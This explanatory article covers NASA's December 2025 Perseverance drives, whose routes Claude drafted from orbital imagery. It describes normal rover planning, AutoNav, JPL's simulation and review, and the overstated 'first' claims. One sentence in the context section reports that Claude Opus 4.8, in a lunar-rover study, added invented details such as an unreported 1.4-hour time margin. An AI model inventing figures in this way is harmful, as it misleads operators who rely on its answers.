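# The Perseverance rover drives planned by Anthropic's Claude in December 2025

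## How a Mars rover drive is normally planned

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres on Mars along routes that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had drafted. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built the rover and runs it for NASA, supplied the data, checked the routes and sent them to Mars. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) gives the dates and distances.

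Perseverance is a car-sized, six-wheeled rover. It landed in February 2021 in Jezero Crater, the site of an ancient lake, to study the geology and collect rock samples. By December 2025 it had climbed out of the crater and was exploring the rim and the ground beyond.

### Why nobody steers a rover live

The time a radio signal takes to reach Mars changes as Earth and Mars circle the Sun. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives a distance of 362 million km for these drives. At the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second, a signal takes about 20 minutes to travel that far one way. JPL cites an average distance of 225 million km, which takes roughly 12.5 minutes.

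If someone tried to steer the rover live from Earth, a picture of a boulder would take 20 minutes to reach them, and the command to stop would take another 20 minutes to get back. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) gives the rover's top speed as 4.2 cm per second. At that speed, it would roll about 100 metres before the command arrived.

Contact is also intermittent. The rover generally has to stand still during a communication pass, whether the signal goes straight to Earth or through an orbiter. A JPL team therefore writes a plan for one or more whole sols (a sol is a Martian day, about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day), sends it, and learns later how it went.

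### An ordinary planning day

Rover planners, also called rover drivers, are the engineers who plan the drives and write the driving commands. Rankin and colleagues describe the planners' work during 31 sols in the spring of 2022, when Perseverance covered 5 km with most of its science on hold. The pace was exceptional and the team had trimmed its usual procedures, but the paper clearly shows the order of the planning steps.

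A shift starts with the data from the last drive. An analyst looks for faults that stopped the rover early, checks that all the wheels are on the ground, and searches the newest pictures for hazards near or under the vehicle. The analyst then gives a "Go" or "No-Go" for further driving. During the 2022 campaign, the analysts gave only one "No-Go", after a software bug reset the rover's computer mid-drive.

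The team also has to work out where the rover is. Mars has no satellite navigation, so mapping experts compare a panorama from the rover with pictures taken from orbit. This can take a day or more, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026).

The planners then turn to the route. A smaller group has usually drawn its general course in advance on maps made from orbital images. Most of these images come from HiRISE, the high-resolution camera on NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter. Each map pixel covers 30 to 60 cm of ground, so the maps show large boulders, outcrops and sand ripples but not small rocks. Planners can calculate slopes from digital elevation models, which are grids of ground heights.

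This stage takes a good deal of judgement. In 2022 the straight line to the rover's destination was 2.4 km long, but it crossed Seitah, a region of rocky outcrops and sand ripples where the planners expected the rover to cover less than 50 metres on many sols. They chose a 4.8 km detour across easier ground, where they expected 200 to 250 metres a sol. At those rates the detour would take 19 to 24 driving sols, compared with 48 for the direct line at 50 metres a sol. Perseverance completed the detour in 24 drives.

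For the first stretch of a new drive, planners use images from the navigation cameras on the rover's mast, which show the ground better than the orbital map does. They build a 3D model of the surrounding ground from these images and sometimes wear 3D glasses to study the relief. Where the images are good enough, a planner typically sets the exact path for up to 30 metres.

The planner places waypoints at fixed locations, where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. JPL says waypoints are usually no more than 100 metres apart. In the 2022 campaign, they were about 120 metres apart or less. The planner also draws keep-out zones around places the rover must not enter, such as a possible sand trap or a rock that the scientists want undisturbed.

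Perseverance's planners now create most driving commands by drawing the drive on a map in a program called MobSketch, instead of writing the commands line by line. Prepared templates turn the drawing into a command sequence. When a planner drags a waypoint to a new position, the program rewrites the commands to match.

The planners then simulate the drive over the terrain model and use other tools to estimate its duration and check the commands for consistency. JPL also has a digital twin, a software replica of the rover, for testing commands before sending them.

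The plan also has to fit the rover's short working day. Motors and cameras must warm up in the morning, and a low Sun spoils the pictures the rover steers by. In the 2022 campaign, the team never managed to plan more than four and a quarter hours of driving in one sol.

Once the team has signed off, the commands go out through the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of large radio antennas. The rover carries them out the following day, according to JPL's *NASA’s Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover ‘Takes the Wheel’* (2021). A Friday plan usually has to cover three sols, so that the rover has work over the weekend.

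Sometimes the planners have to write the next plan before they know how the last drive ended. On sols 407 to 409 of the mission, the data from each drive arrived too late for the next shift. The planners sent the old list of waypoints again with new ones added at the end, and the rover resumed from wherever it had stopped. It covered 699.9 metres this way.

### What can go wrong

A rover can slide, tip over, spin its wheels or get stuck, and nobody is there to pull it out. Spirit, one of two NASA rovers that landed in 2004, is the standard example of a rover getting stuck.

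In the spring of 2009, Spirit was heading for a nearby mound when it bogged down at a site the team called Troy. According to NASA, its wheels broke through a darker surface layer that had covered soft soil. The Planetary Society's *Highlights from today's Spirit press briefing* adds that the left wheels had gone through a crust into soft sand rich in sulfates. The wheels sank deeper as Spirit tried to drive out, and JPL's *Soft Ground Puts Spirit in Danger Despite Gain in Daily Energy* (2009) reported that the five still turning were about halfway into the ground.

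Months of further attempts failed, and in January 2010 NASA declared the rover a stationary research platform, in an announcement that Astronomy reprinted as *Scientists declare Spirit a stationary research platform* (2010). Anthropic writes that Spirit "never moved again" after entering the trap, which is slightly too strong. NASA's *Mission News* (2010) includes a picture taken after a short backward drive on 23 January 2010, although Spirit did not get free.

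### How AutoNav steers between waypoints

A waypoint 100 metres away gives the rover a destination, and the onboard navigation software, AutoNav, works out how to get past the rocks on the way. Perseverance carries an improved version called Enhanced Navigation (ENav), which checks the terrain up to 15 metres ahead, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025).

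The cycle begins with the left and right cameras taking a pair of pictures, roughly once for every metre driven. The cameras view the ground from slightly different positions, so a nearby rock shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one. The software uses these shifts to calculate a three-dimensional cloud of points.

It then sorts the points into a grid around the rover and gives each cell the average height of the points in it. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) calls the result a "2.5D" map, because each cell holds just one height.

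A second, coarser map assigns each patch of ground a penalty for crossing it. The software fits a flat plane to the points in a patch and measures how steeply the plane tilts and how far the points lie from it, which indicates roughness. Tilt, roughness and the time needed to cross can all add to the penalty. If the tilt is extreme, if no plane fits, or if the patch breaks a boundary the planners drew, the penalty is infinite and the rover is not allowed to go there.

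In the last step, ENav chooses a path. It generates a branching set of candidates, ranks them, and works down the list checking whether the rover would have enough clearance over the ground. This check takes most of the computing time, so the software stops at a cut-off and picks the best path it has checked by then. *MLNav* (2022) notes that this can leave a better path further down the list unchecked.

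Perseverance does all of this while its wheels are turning, which JPL calls "thinking while driving". Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity had to pause for about two minutes at each step when they navigated by themselves, so their planners mostly used AutoNav to add tens of metres to the end of a drive. Perseverance has a second computer for image processing and usually does not pause.

Perseverance has covered more than 90% of its distance with AutoNav, compared with about 5% for Spirit and Opportunity, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). On 11 October 2026 its total reached 45.22 km, breaking Opportunity's record of 45.16 km.

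*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) also gives the 90% figure, but it includes a breakdown of the distance by driving mode, up to the day after the second Claude drive. The rover steered itself around obstacles for 75% of that distance and simply followed a path from Earth for 23%. The most likely explanation is that the 90% includes stretches where AutoNav mapped the ground but did not choose the path. JPL says the rover used AutoNav "to evaluate the terrain".

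By December 2025, drives of 210 and 246 metres were not unusual for Perseverance. Its single-sol record, set in June 2025, is 411.7 metres.

### Where AutoNav falls short

AutoNav surveys the terrain from the rover, at most a couple of metres above the ground, so a ridge or large rock can block its view. It can find a way round a boulder but cannot detect a valley full of boulders that is out of sight. The orbital map is therefore very important for choosing waypoints.

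AutoNav is also deliberately cautious. For the first years of the mission, its settings ruled out any slope steeper than 16 degrees. That was enough for nearly all of the crater floor, but in the spring of 2024 the rover spent two months on ground too steep or rocky for AutoNav. JPL has since relaxed some of the limits.

Sand is a harder problem because a map of the terrain's shape does not show how far the wheels will slip, and smooth ground can look safe. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (Chiu, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) defines slip as the distance between two estimates of the rover's position, one from the turning of the wheels and one from camera images, divided by the distance the wheels should have covered. Slip is 0 when the wheels grip perfectly and 1 when they spin on the spot.

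Maimone and colleagues describe a hill on the crater rim, Summerland Trail, that Perseverance's planners had expected to be simple because it resembled ground that rovers had crossed before. The soil was loose, and repeated drives ended in faults until the planners found a firmer route up the northern side, where rocks poked through. At another site, Midtoya, slip exceeded 94%, so the rover advanced less than 6 cm for every metre its wheels turned. The science team gave up on reaching the bedrock there.

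These cases show that both human planners and AutoNav can misjudge terrain. Planners can recognise a sand ripple in a picture and draw a keep-out zone around it, which the standard software cannot do, but they too misjudged Summerland Trail.

Position estimates remain a weakness. The rover tracks its movement by comparing successive camera images, and small errors add up, so the estimate can be off by as much as 35 metres on a long drive. Keep-out zones are of little use when the rover's distance from them is uncertain. In 2022, Perseverance stopped about 470 metres into a weekend plan, in front of a narrow corridor between two craters, because its position had become so uncertain that AutoNav could find no path guaranteed to miss the keep-out zones on either side.

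JPL now has a system, Mars Global Localization, that lets the rover find its own position to within about 25 cm in about two minutes by comparing a panorama with an orbital map stored on board. The rover first used it successfully in regular operations on 2 February 2026, eight weeks after the Claude drives, so in December it still depended on people for an exact position.

In normal operations, people choose the waypoints and AutoNav finds the way between them. In the December test, Claude drafted the waypoints, and AutoNav still found the way between them.

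## How Claude drafted the two routes

Claude drafted the routes on Earth before the rover moved. AutoNav, not Claude, reacted to what the rover encountered during the drives. JPL's animation of the second drive, *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, uses black lines in front of the rover to mark the paths AutoNav was evaluating from moment to moment.

### The material Claude worked from

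According to JPL, Claude used HiRISE images and slope data from digital elevation models. Anthropic says it also used the data and experience that JPL's engineers had built up over years of driving the rover.

The images show what kind of ground lies ahead. From an altitude of 300 km, each HiRISE pixel covers 30 cm of Mars, enough to contain a rock the size of a football, according to the US Geological Survey guide *Working with MRO HiRISE Data*. It generally takes at least three pixels to show an object's shape, so the smallest features the camera can resolve are about a metre across, and only if they stand out from their surroundings.

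A typical HiRISE image is 20,000 pixels wide and 40,000 high, which covers about 6 by 12 km at 30 cm per pixel. The 246-metre drive would span at most 820 pixels, so each route took up a tiny part of such an image.

The elevation model shows how steep the ground is, which is hard to judge from a picture taken from above. Mappers can calculate heights by comparing two orbital images of the same ground taken from different angles, much as the rover does with its left and right cameras. The HiRISE team planned about 1,000 such pairs and aimed to measure heights to better than 25 cm, according to *Mars reconnaissance orbiter's high resolution imaging science experiment (HiRISE)* (2007). A rise of 2.9 metres over 10 horizontal metres, for example, is a slope of about 16 degrees, AutoNav's old limit.

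Neither input directly shows how firm the ground is, and soft ground was the problem at Summerland Trail. Guidance from past driving experience could help, for example with a rule about which kinds of sand to avoid, but Anthropic does not list what the engineers included in that guidance.

### Why one prompt was not enough

Anthropic describes the Claude that planned the drives as the same model people use to draft emails and build software. A general model may have learned a lot about Mars rovers from public text, but it would not know where Perseverance was parked that week, where the team wanted it to go, or which risks JPL's planners accepted at the time. Anthropic writes that Claude needed this kind of context before it could plot waypoints effectively.

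An experiment on a related task gives an idea of how much context can matter. Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, built an assistant that answers questions about plans for a Moon rover. A conventional planning program makes the plans, and a language model explains them. The researchers put 115 questions to several versions of the assistant and measured how often the answers were faithful to the planner's results and the source documents. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the language model, the results were:

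| What the model received | Faithful answers |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 26.7% |
| The question and general instructions | 56.1% |
| Instructions and tools for running the planner | 72.6% |
| Instructions, tools and mission documents | 90.9% |

Some of this gain is unsurprising, since nobody could say how much time a plan leaves to spare without seeing it. Explaining a route is also easier than drawing one, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well Claude would plan a drive. Even with good context, Claude Opus 4.8 often added invented details to correct answers when Ho and colleagues used it in place of GPT-5.4. One was a time margin of 1.4 hours that none of the tools had reported.

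The other reason for not relying on one prompt is that route planning takes many steps. JPL's engineers set up the process in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for having Claude work through a task in stages. There the model can open files, write a small program, run it, read the result and decide what to do next. This lets it draft part of a route, test it and return to it later, whereas a chatbot answering a single prompt has to produce the whole route at once.

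### From a picture to coordinates

JPL describes the AI it used as a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Such a model typically cuts an image into small patches, then converts the patches and the words of the prompt into lists of numbers. Its training on images paired with text lets it connect a phrase such as "sand ripples" with the patches that show them.

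For each route, Claude first identified bedrock, outcrops, hazardous boulder fields and sand ripples. Bedrock usually gives the wheels a firm surface, while ripples can trap them.

The model then has to locate these things. A vision-language model can write the column and row of a point in an image as text, and simple arithmetic converts these coordinates into a position on Mars. Suppose north is at the top of the map, each pixel covers 30 cm, and a clear spot lies 100 pixels to the right of the rover and 40 pixels above it. The spot is then 30 metres east and 12 metres north. A short program can do this for every point on a route and look up the slope at each one.

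This is how the conversion works in general, but neither JPL nor Anthropic has explained how Claude read positions off the map. The method matters because a model can recognise a field of ripples correctly and still put its edge in the wrong place. An error of ten pixels would move the edge by three metres, roughly the length of the rover.

*VLM-Empowered Multi-Mode System for Efficient and Safe Planetary Navigation* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a different use of a vision-language model. OpenAI's GPT-4V looked at the terrain ahead of a simulated Mars rover every five seconds and classed it as flat, rocky or challenging. The class determined how carefully the rover drove, from 2 metres per second with no obstacle detection on flat ground to 0.5 metres per second with full terrain mapping on challenging ground. People or a separate program chose the waypoints beforehand. Claude,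 by contrast, proposed where Perseverance should go but did not control how the rover handled the ground on the way.

### Ten-metre segments

Anthropic writes that Claude laid out the route point by point, joining ten-metre segments into a continuous path. Each segment is about 33 HiRISE pixels long. At that length, the 246-metre drive would have about 25 segments and the 210-metre drive 21. These figures come from simple division, as neither organisation has published a segment count.

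The true number for the second drive was probably a little lower, because Claude did not plan all of it. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* shows the planned and actual routes on an orbital image. Short blue lines at the start mark a stretch that the human rover drivers planned from the rover's pictures of the ground ahead.

The same map shows seven waypoints, far fewer than 25, according to the image description in JPL's announcement. That is roughly one every 35 metres. Most likely, Claude built the line from ten-metre segments, and only some of the joins became waypoints. The map may also leave some waypoints out.

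A route built from short pieces can lead into a dead end even when each piece looks fine, for example if a gap between two outcrops closes further on. The planner then has to go back and move earlier points. Anthropic says Claude criticised its own route after the first draft and suggested revisions, but does not say what Claude changed or how many rounds it went through.

This kind of self-review can catch a segment that clips a boulder field or crosses too steep a slope, if the hazard is on the map. It cannot find a rock too small to appear in HiRISE images. It is also less independent than a review by someone else, because a model that has mistaken soft sand for firm ground may well do so again. The engineers therefore ran their own checks and simulations before sending anything.

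### Writing the commands

Claude wrote its commands in Rover Markup Language (RML), which Anthropic says was first developed for the Spirit and Opportunity mission. RML is based on XML, a widely used text format that labels what each piece of information is and can be read by both people and programs.

The rover probably never receives this text. *Rapid Diagnostics of Onboard Sequences*, which expands RML as "Robot Markup Language", describes how a server on Earth converts the Curiosity mission's RML files into the binary command files that go to Mars. Perseverance's commands most likely go through a similar step.

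Maxwell, Cooper and colleagues, who drove Spirit and Opportunity, describe writing such commands in *The Best of Both Worlds*. They typically prepared more than 100 commands a day for each rover, and sometimes as many as 500. Some were very simple, such as driving straight backward for 85 cm, while others gave the rover a destination and left it to find the way. Commands could also contain conditions, so that the rover's actions depended on what had happened. The main command for taking a picture had 47 settings. The drivers compared the job to writing hundreds of lines of low-level code every day when a single bug could cost up to 400 million dollars, the approximate price of one rover.

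When a language model writes in a strict format, ordinary software can catch many of its mistakes. The editor that Maxwell and colleagues used checked each command against those the rover accepted and each setting against its valid range. It could immediately flag a misspelt command or an impossible number, but not a valid command that would send the rover into a sand trap.

Anthropic says that an AI wrote the commands sent to Perseverance, while JPL, which does not mention RML, says that generative AI created the waypoints. The two statements are compatible if Claude wrote the driving commands for its part of the route. Anthropic's wording is too broad if it means all the commands the rover received on those days, because human drivers determined the opening stretch of the second drive.

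### Whether Claude saw what human planners see

JPL and Anthropic disagree more clearly about the inputs. JPL says the AI used the same imagery and data that human planners rely on. Anthropic says Claude had not seen the ground-level camera images, which the engineers later used to adjust a route near some sand ripples. Human planners normally use both orbital and ground-level images, so if Claude had only orbital images, it had less information than they do.

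Anthropic's version is probably accurate. It is more specific, and Anthropic had little reason to invent it because it makes the company's model look less well informed. It is also consistent with JPL's own description of the analysis, which mentions only HiRISE images and slope data, and with NASA's map, since the people who planned the opening stretch used images from the rover. JPL's sentence is correct if it refers to long-range planning, which people also do mainly from orbital maps.

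Because of the missing images, Claude had to choose a route without the best available view of the nearby ground, which made its task harder. The task was also narrower, because Claude did not have to combine two very different views of the same place, which rover planners normally do.

### What remains unpublished

The JPL team does not appear to have published a technical paper on how Claude planned the drives. Ho and colleagues mention recent work that used language models to plan Martian rover drives, but their source is JPL's news release.

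Neither JPL nor Anthropic names the version of Claude. JPL refers to "Claude AI models", so the team may have used more than one. The two organisations have not published the prompts, the background material, or how long these took to prepare. Anthropic says the test was meant to show whether Claude could plan as accurately as a human operator, but neither organisation gives an accuracy figure or compares Claude's routes with routes that people drew for the same ground.

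The number of attempts is perhaps the most important missing detail. If the engineers took Claude's first finished route on both days, that would suggest the method is fairly dependable. If they ran the process twenty times and picked the best result, the routes would be much weaker evidence of this, and a good part of the skill would be the engineers' own. The preparation time also matters, because a route that takes Claude minutes to draft saves little work if engineers first spend days assembling the material for it.

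## How the routes were checked and how the drives went

Before sending Claude's routes to Mars, JPL ran them through a simulator and had its rover drivers review them. During the drives, the rover's AutoNav could steer around rocks that nobody had seen. Soft ground was the hazard most likely to get past all of these checks.

### The simulation

JPL says its engineers ran the drive commands through its digital twin of the rover to ensure they were fully compatible with Perseverance's flight software. The engineers verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables in the process. Telemetry is the data a spacecraft reports about itself, such as the current in a motor or the angle of a wheel.

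Anthropic gives the same number but describes the purpose differently. It says the simulation modelled over 500,000 variables to check the rover's projected positions and predict hazards along the route.

Both descriptions can fit a single simulation. To test whether the commands will run properly, a simulator has to move a virtual rover over a model of the terrain and calculate the readings the real rover would send back. Engineers can then search the results for commands the software rejects and for places where the rover tilts too far.

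JPL does not name the program behind its digital twin. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) describes a likely candidate, SSIM, which runs on Earth and closely copies the rover's flight software. The team needed it to validate command loads, the packages of commands sent to the rover. SSIM is well suited to testing compatibility because a command that would fail on Mars should also fail in the copy.

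The half a million variables describe how much detail the simulation tracked, not how many times the route was tested. Neither organisation explains how it counted them, but a simulator that recorded 1,000 readings at 500 moments, for example, would produce 500,000 values. A route of the same length could produce just as many even if it ended in a sand trap.

Payload's *Mars Rover Drives with the Help of Anthropic AI* credits Claude with modelling the 500,000 variables, but JPL and Anthropic both describe that simulation as a check on Claude's work.

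The simulation is also only as good as its terrain model, which can miss small rocks and loose soil like that at Summerland Trail.

Anthropic says the mission uses this simulation every day, so Claude's routes went through the same test as routes drawn by people. But automated checks have never covered everything. In their account of the preparations for landing, Hazelrig and colleagues list about 800 flight rules, the operating limits a plan must stay within, and say software checked only about 60 of them. That share may well have grown since, but people still review the plans.

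### What the engineers changed

According to Anthropic, JPL's engineers found that Claude's plans needed only minor changes. In the one example it gives, the route ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did, and the rover drivers split the route more precisely there than Claude had.

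Anthropic does not explain how the drivers split the route. Most likely, they divided that stretch into shorter legs with more carefully placed waypoints. AutoNav can vary the rover's path between distant waypoints and may treat a low ripple as passable, so shorter legs would leave the rover less room to stray into the sand.

A rough calculation shows why the better pictures mattered. If the corridor was 6 metres wide, or 20 HiRISE pixels, and the edge of the ripples was uncertain by three pixels on each side, only 4.2 metres would certainly be clear. Perseverance is about 2.7 metres wide, so it would have about 75 cm to spare on each side.

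A person with only the orbital images might have drawn the same line, so the example does not show that Claude misread the map. Giving Claude the ground-level images might have solved the problem, although neither organisation has reported trying this.

The review worked here because the drivers had images from the rover's cameras that Claude lacked. But those cameras show only the ground visible from places the rover has already been. Further along the route, the drivers would have relied mostly on the same orbital data as Claude, so they would have been less likely to catch its mistakes.

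Anthropic also does not say how many waypoints the engineers moved, how far they moved them, or which of the two drives the corridor was on, so it is hard to know what "minor" means. JPL did not mention any changes in its announcement. Even a small correction can be important, since moving the path by a metre could keep a wheel out of a ripple. It is unknown whether the rover would have got into trouble on Claude's original route.

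### Safeguards during the drive

Once Perseverance was moving, AutoNav compared the paths that appear as black lines in JPL's animation. In the simulations for *MLNav*, the standard software started with 14 possible turns on the spot. After each turn, it could choose any of 11 three-metre arcs, and then any of 11 more. That gives 1,694 possible paths, each about six metres long. AutoNav worked on the same principle on Mars, though its settings may have been different.

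NASA's map of the second drive shows another restriction, a series of pale green boxes called keep-in zones. AutoNav could choose paths only inside them, whereas a keep-out zone excludes just one known danger. NASA does not say whether Claude or the engineers drew the boxes.

If rocks block every path inside such a zone, the rover stops. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) treats most of these stops as normal, since the rover has avoided an obstacle that nobody knew about. Even a good drive usually ends in a "fault", because AutoNav keeps going until its allotted time runs out and the software logs the cut-off as a fault.

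AutoNav offers little protection against sand, but the rover also measures wheel slip and stops if it exceeds a set limit. Maimone and colleagues describe a drive in December 2024 over ground so featureless that the camera-based measurement kept failing. The planners accepted one successful measurement every 20 metres, because the rover is designed to be able to free itself even after its wheels have turned that far without moving it forward. Slip checks can therefore stop the rover before it digs in too deeply, but only after it has driven onto the bad ground.

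### The two drives

Perseverance drove 210 metres on sol 1707 and 246 metres on sol 1709, a total of 456 metres. Anthropic's figure of about 400 metres is either loosely rounded or excludes the distance that people planned.

The second drive took two and a half hours, according to JPL, so the rover averaged about 98 metres an hour. That is close to its usual average when avoiding obstacles by itself, which Maimone and colleagues put at about 93 metres an hour. The rover's top speed is 151 metres an hour, but it has to stop to steer. Neither JPL nor Anthropic gives a time for the first drive.

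Both drives were longer than usual. Verma and colleagues report that 143 AutoNav drives up to September 2024 averaged 130 metres, with a standard deviation of 81 metres. The first Claude drive was about one standard deviation longer than average, and the second about one and a half. This is mild evidence that the routes were good, because a route full of obstacles would have slowed or stopped the rover. But the length of a drive also depends on the terrain and how much time the team sets aside.

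Anthropic says the rover successfully drove the planned path. Neither organisation has published the rover's slip or tilt, any faults, or the distance between the planned and actual end points. Maimone and colleagues' review of the mission's robotic operations covers both dates but gives no separate results for these drives.

### Why the planned and actual paths differ

On NASA's map, magenta lines show where the wheels would go if the rover followed the AI's waypoints, and orange lines show the rover's actual path. According to the image description in JPL's announcement, the two match very closely.

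Some difference between the planned and driven routes is normal, because AutoNav can leave the straight line between waypoints to get around a rock. The rover also moves in a series of arcs, so it cannot follow every bend in a drawn line exactly. The rover drivers also set the first stretch themselves.

The close match suggests that AutoNav did not have to make any large detours, which is some evidence that the route was good. But the keep-in zones would have kept the rover near the planned line anyway, so if the route had been badly blocked, the rover would probably have stopped early instead of making a long detour.

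The orange track on the map may also be some metres off. It is based on data the rover sent back after the drive, and the rover's estimate of its own position drifts. NASA does not say whether anyone corrected the track against the orbital image.

The map also doesn't show how much the engineers changed Claude's draft. NASA describes the magenta line as based on "AI-processed waypoints", which could mean the draft or the version after review. If it is the reviewed version, a close match between the line and the rover's actual path is better evidence of how well the rover followed its final instructions than of how good Claude's draft was.

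### How much two successes prove

Two successful drives are weak evidence of how often the method would fail. If every drive independently had the same chance of failure, *p*, the chance of two successes would be (1 − *p*)². With a failure rate of 78%, this is 0.22 × 0.22, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, two successes therefore rule out only failure rates above 78%.

The same calculation shows how many successes in a row it would take to do better:

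| Successful drives in a row | Highest failure rate still compatible at the 95% level |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

The real failure rate is almost certainly far below 78%, because AutoNav had a long record by then and the engineers would not have sent a plan they expected to fail. The calculation shows only how little the two drives add to what people already knew.

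Ordinary operations are a rough comparison. In the 2022 campaign that Rankin and colleagues describe, the team planned 27 drives and 24 went ahead. Problems on board stopped two, and a fault in a ground tool kept the third from being sent. At that rate, two drives in a row would go ahead about 79% of the time, compared with 25% for a method that failed half the time. The December result is therefore only about three times as likely at the 2022 rate as with the less reliable method.

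Also, any failure rate calculated this way applies to Claude, the reviewers and AutoNav together. A poor draft could still lead to a successful drive if the engineers corrected it or AutoNav found a way around the rocks. For example, Verma and colleagues describe a route planned by people west of a site called Emerald Lake. The team expected the boulders there to cause AutoNav trouble, but it got through fairly easily. On the rougher ground of spring 2024, AutoNav repeatedly failed to find a path. A test on easy ground would miss weaknesses in a route that would cause problems on harder ground.

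The two drives were only two sols apart, so they probably crossed similar terrain. To learn more about Claude's own contribution without risking the rover, JPL could have Claude draft routes over ground that Perseverance has already crossed, then count how often experienced drivers would reject or change them. Neither JPL nor Anthropic has published such a test.

### The estimate of halved planning time

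Anthropic writes that the engineers estimate Claude will halve route-planning time and make the drives more consistent. JPL's announcement does not include this forecast. Neither organisation has published the hours spent on these two plans or on comparable plans made by people.

Payload first reports the figure as an estimate but later says, without giving a measurement, that the whole process took far less time than "manually mapping out each wheel turn". The comparison is also misleading because rover planners normally leave most of the steering to AutoNav.

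A useful measurement of the time saved would have to include preparation and review. Suppose a route normally takes planners two hours and Claude reduces that to one. If they need an extra half hour to check a route they did not draw themselves, the saving falls to half an hour. If engineers also spent 40 hours assembling the background material, it would take 80 drives to recover that time. They would recover it sooner if other teams could use the material, and perhaps never if they had to rebuild much of it for each new area.

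Route planning is also only part of the working day. Hazelrig and colleagues say that in 2018 the mission plan called for a planning process that would take five hours by the time the rover landed. If route planning took one of those hours, halving that time would shorten the whole process by 10%.

Anthropic expects the time saved to let the team fit in more drives. That may be optimistic, because the rover's short working day also limits driving.

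The team's workload is a better reason to want faster planning. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left the robotic operations team between September 2024 and December 2025, which cut its size by 53%, and that the mission could replace only 40% of them because of budget cuts. Reducing planning time by much less than half would still help a team with so many unfilled positions.

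## In what sense it was a first, and what followed

JPL and Anthropic both present the December drives as the first drives beyond Earth planned by an AI. The claim is reasonable if it means they were the first for which generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, drafted the route. Other kinds of AI had chosen paths and schedules on Mars for years, and people did part of the planning for these drives.

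### How the claim grew

JPL's first public description of the test was the most modest. On 10 December 2025, the day of the second drive, JPL opened its Rover Operations Center to share with companies and universities its experience of running rovers. JPL (2025) reported in *NASA JPL Unveils Rover Operations Center for Moon, Mars Missions* that the Perseverance team had shown guests how generative AI "can assist rover planners" in creating routes. JPL called this the team's first use of generative AI for this work and did not name Anthropic or Claude.

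Seven weeks later, on 30 January 2026, JPL used much stronger wording. It announced the first AI-planned drives on another world and wrote below the headline that the team had created a safe route "without the input of human route planners". In a picture caption in the same announcement, JPL was more cautious, writing only that generative AI could be "incorporated into rover route planning".

The line below the headline is wrong if taken literally. JPL's engineers gave Claude material from their years of driving the rover. Rover drivers planned the opening stretch of the second drive and changed the route between the sand ripples. The line is defensible only in the narrow sense that no person drew the first draft of Claude's part of the route.

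Anthropic's *The first AI-planned drive on another planet* describes Claude's role in two ways, one much stronger than the other. It says that an AI had written the rover's commands for the first time, but also that human experts had always done the planning before and that this time Claude "lent a hand". The second description is almost too modest, since Claude drafted most of the route, but it makes clear that people and Claude shared the work.

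Ordinary software such as MobSketch had been writing rover commands for years, so the statement about commands needs some qualification. Claude differed in that it both chose the route and wrote the commands for it.

JPL's claim is also broader than Anthropic's, because "another world" includes the Moon. China has operated rovers on the Moon and Mars, but JPL supports its claim only with the 28-year history of its own rovers and does not discuss how Chinese teams plan their routes. The claim is probably still right for generative AI, because models that can do this work are only a few years old.

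### How the press reported it

Several news reports claimed more than either organisation did. Kuthunur's Space.com article, *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI* (2026), describes a drive "fully planned by artificial intelligence" and routes planned "without manual input". NDTV's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Creates History By completing First Autonomous AI-Planned Drive* adds the word "autonomous" and refers to Claude as "cloud AI models". Claude worked on Earth, and engineers set up its task and checked its results. The autonomous part of the drives was AutoNav's steering.

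*Artificial Intelligence just drove NASA's robotic rover on Mars*, a headline in BBC Sky at Night Magazine, describes Claude's planning as driving. If any AI drove the rover, it was AutoNav, which had been doing so for years.

Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* (2026) makes the same mistake. It opens by describing a route "planned and executed entirely" by a vision-language model, but later contradicts this by mentioning AutoNav and "a few manual tweaks" by the team. Payload was more careful. Its headline says the rover drove "with the Help of Anthropic AI", and its article describes the engineers as handing over much of the planning and supervising the result.

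JPL bears some responsibility for the exaggeration. NDTV and BBC Sky at Night Magazine closely paraphrase JPL's line about human planners, and its announcement left out the engineers' changes to the route.

### The case for calling it a first

By the standard applied to human rover planners, Claude planned most of these two drives, even though people checked its work. When a human planner drafts a route, colleagues review it, a simulator tests it and AutoNav steers between the waypoints, but people would still say that the planner planned the drive. The stretch that people planned themselves is a stronger objection to crediting Claude, but it is short on NASA's map of the second drive.

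Claude also did a real job in a working mission. Trained specialists normally draft the routes, which requires judgement about ground that no rover has visited. Cheng and colleagues tested their language model on a simulated rover, whereas JPL sent Claude's routes to a real one, which cost about $2.4 billion according to Payload. The engineers must have thought the drafts were good, although the usual checks kept the extra risk small.

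The strongest support for the claim is that Claude is a general-purpose model, whereas engineers built AutoNav only to steer rovers. If a general model can draft routes when given the right background material, a mission could get planning help without first developing a dedicated program, provided the material does not take too long to prepare.

### Earlier AI on Mars

Researchers have long used the term AI for software that searches through possible paths or schedules. By that definition, AI was planning parts of rover drives two decades before Claude did.

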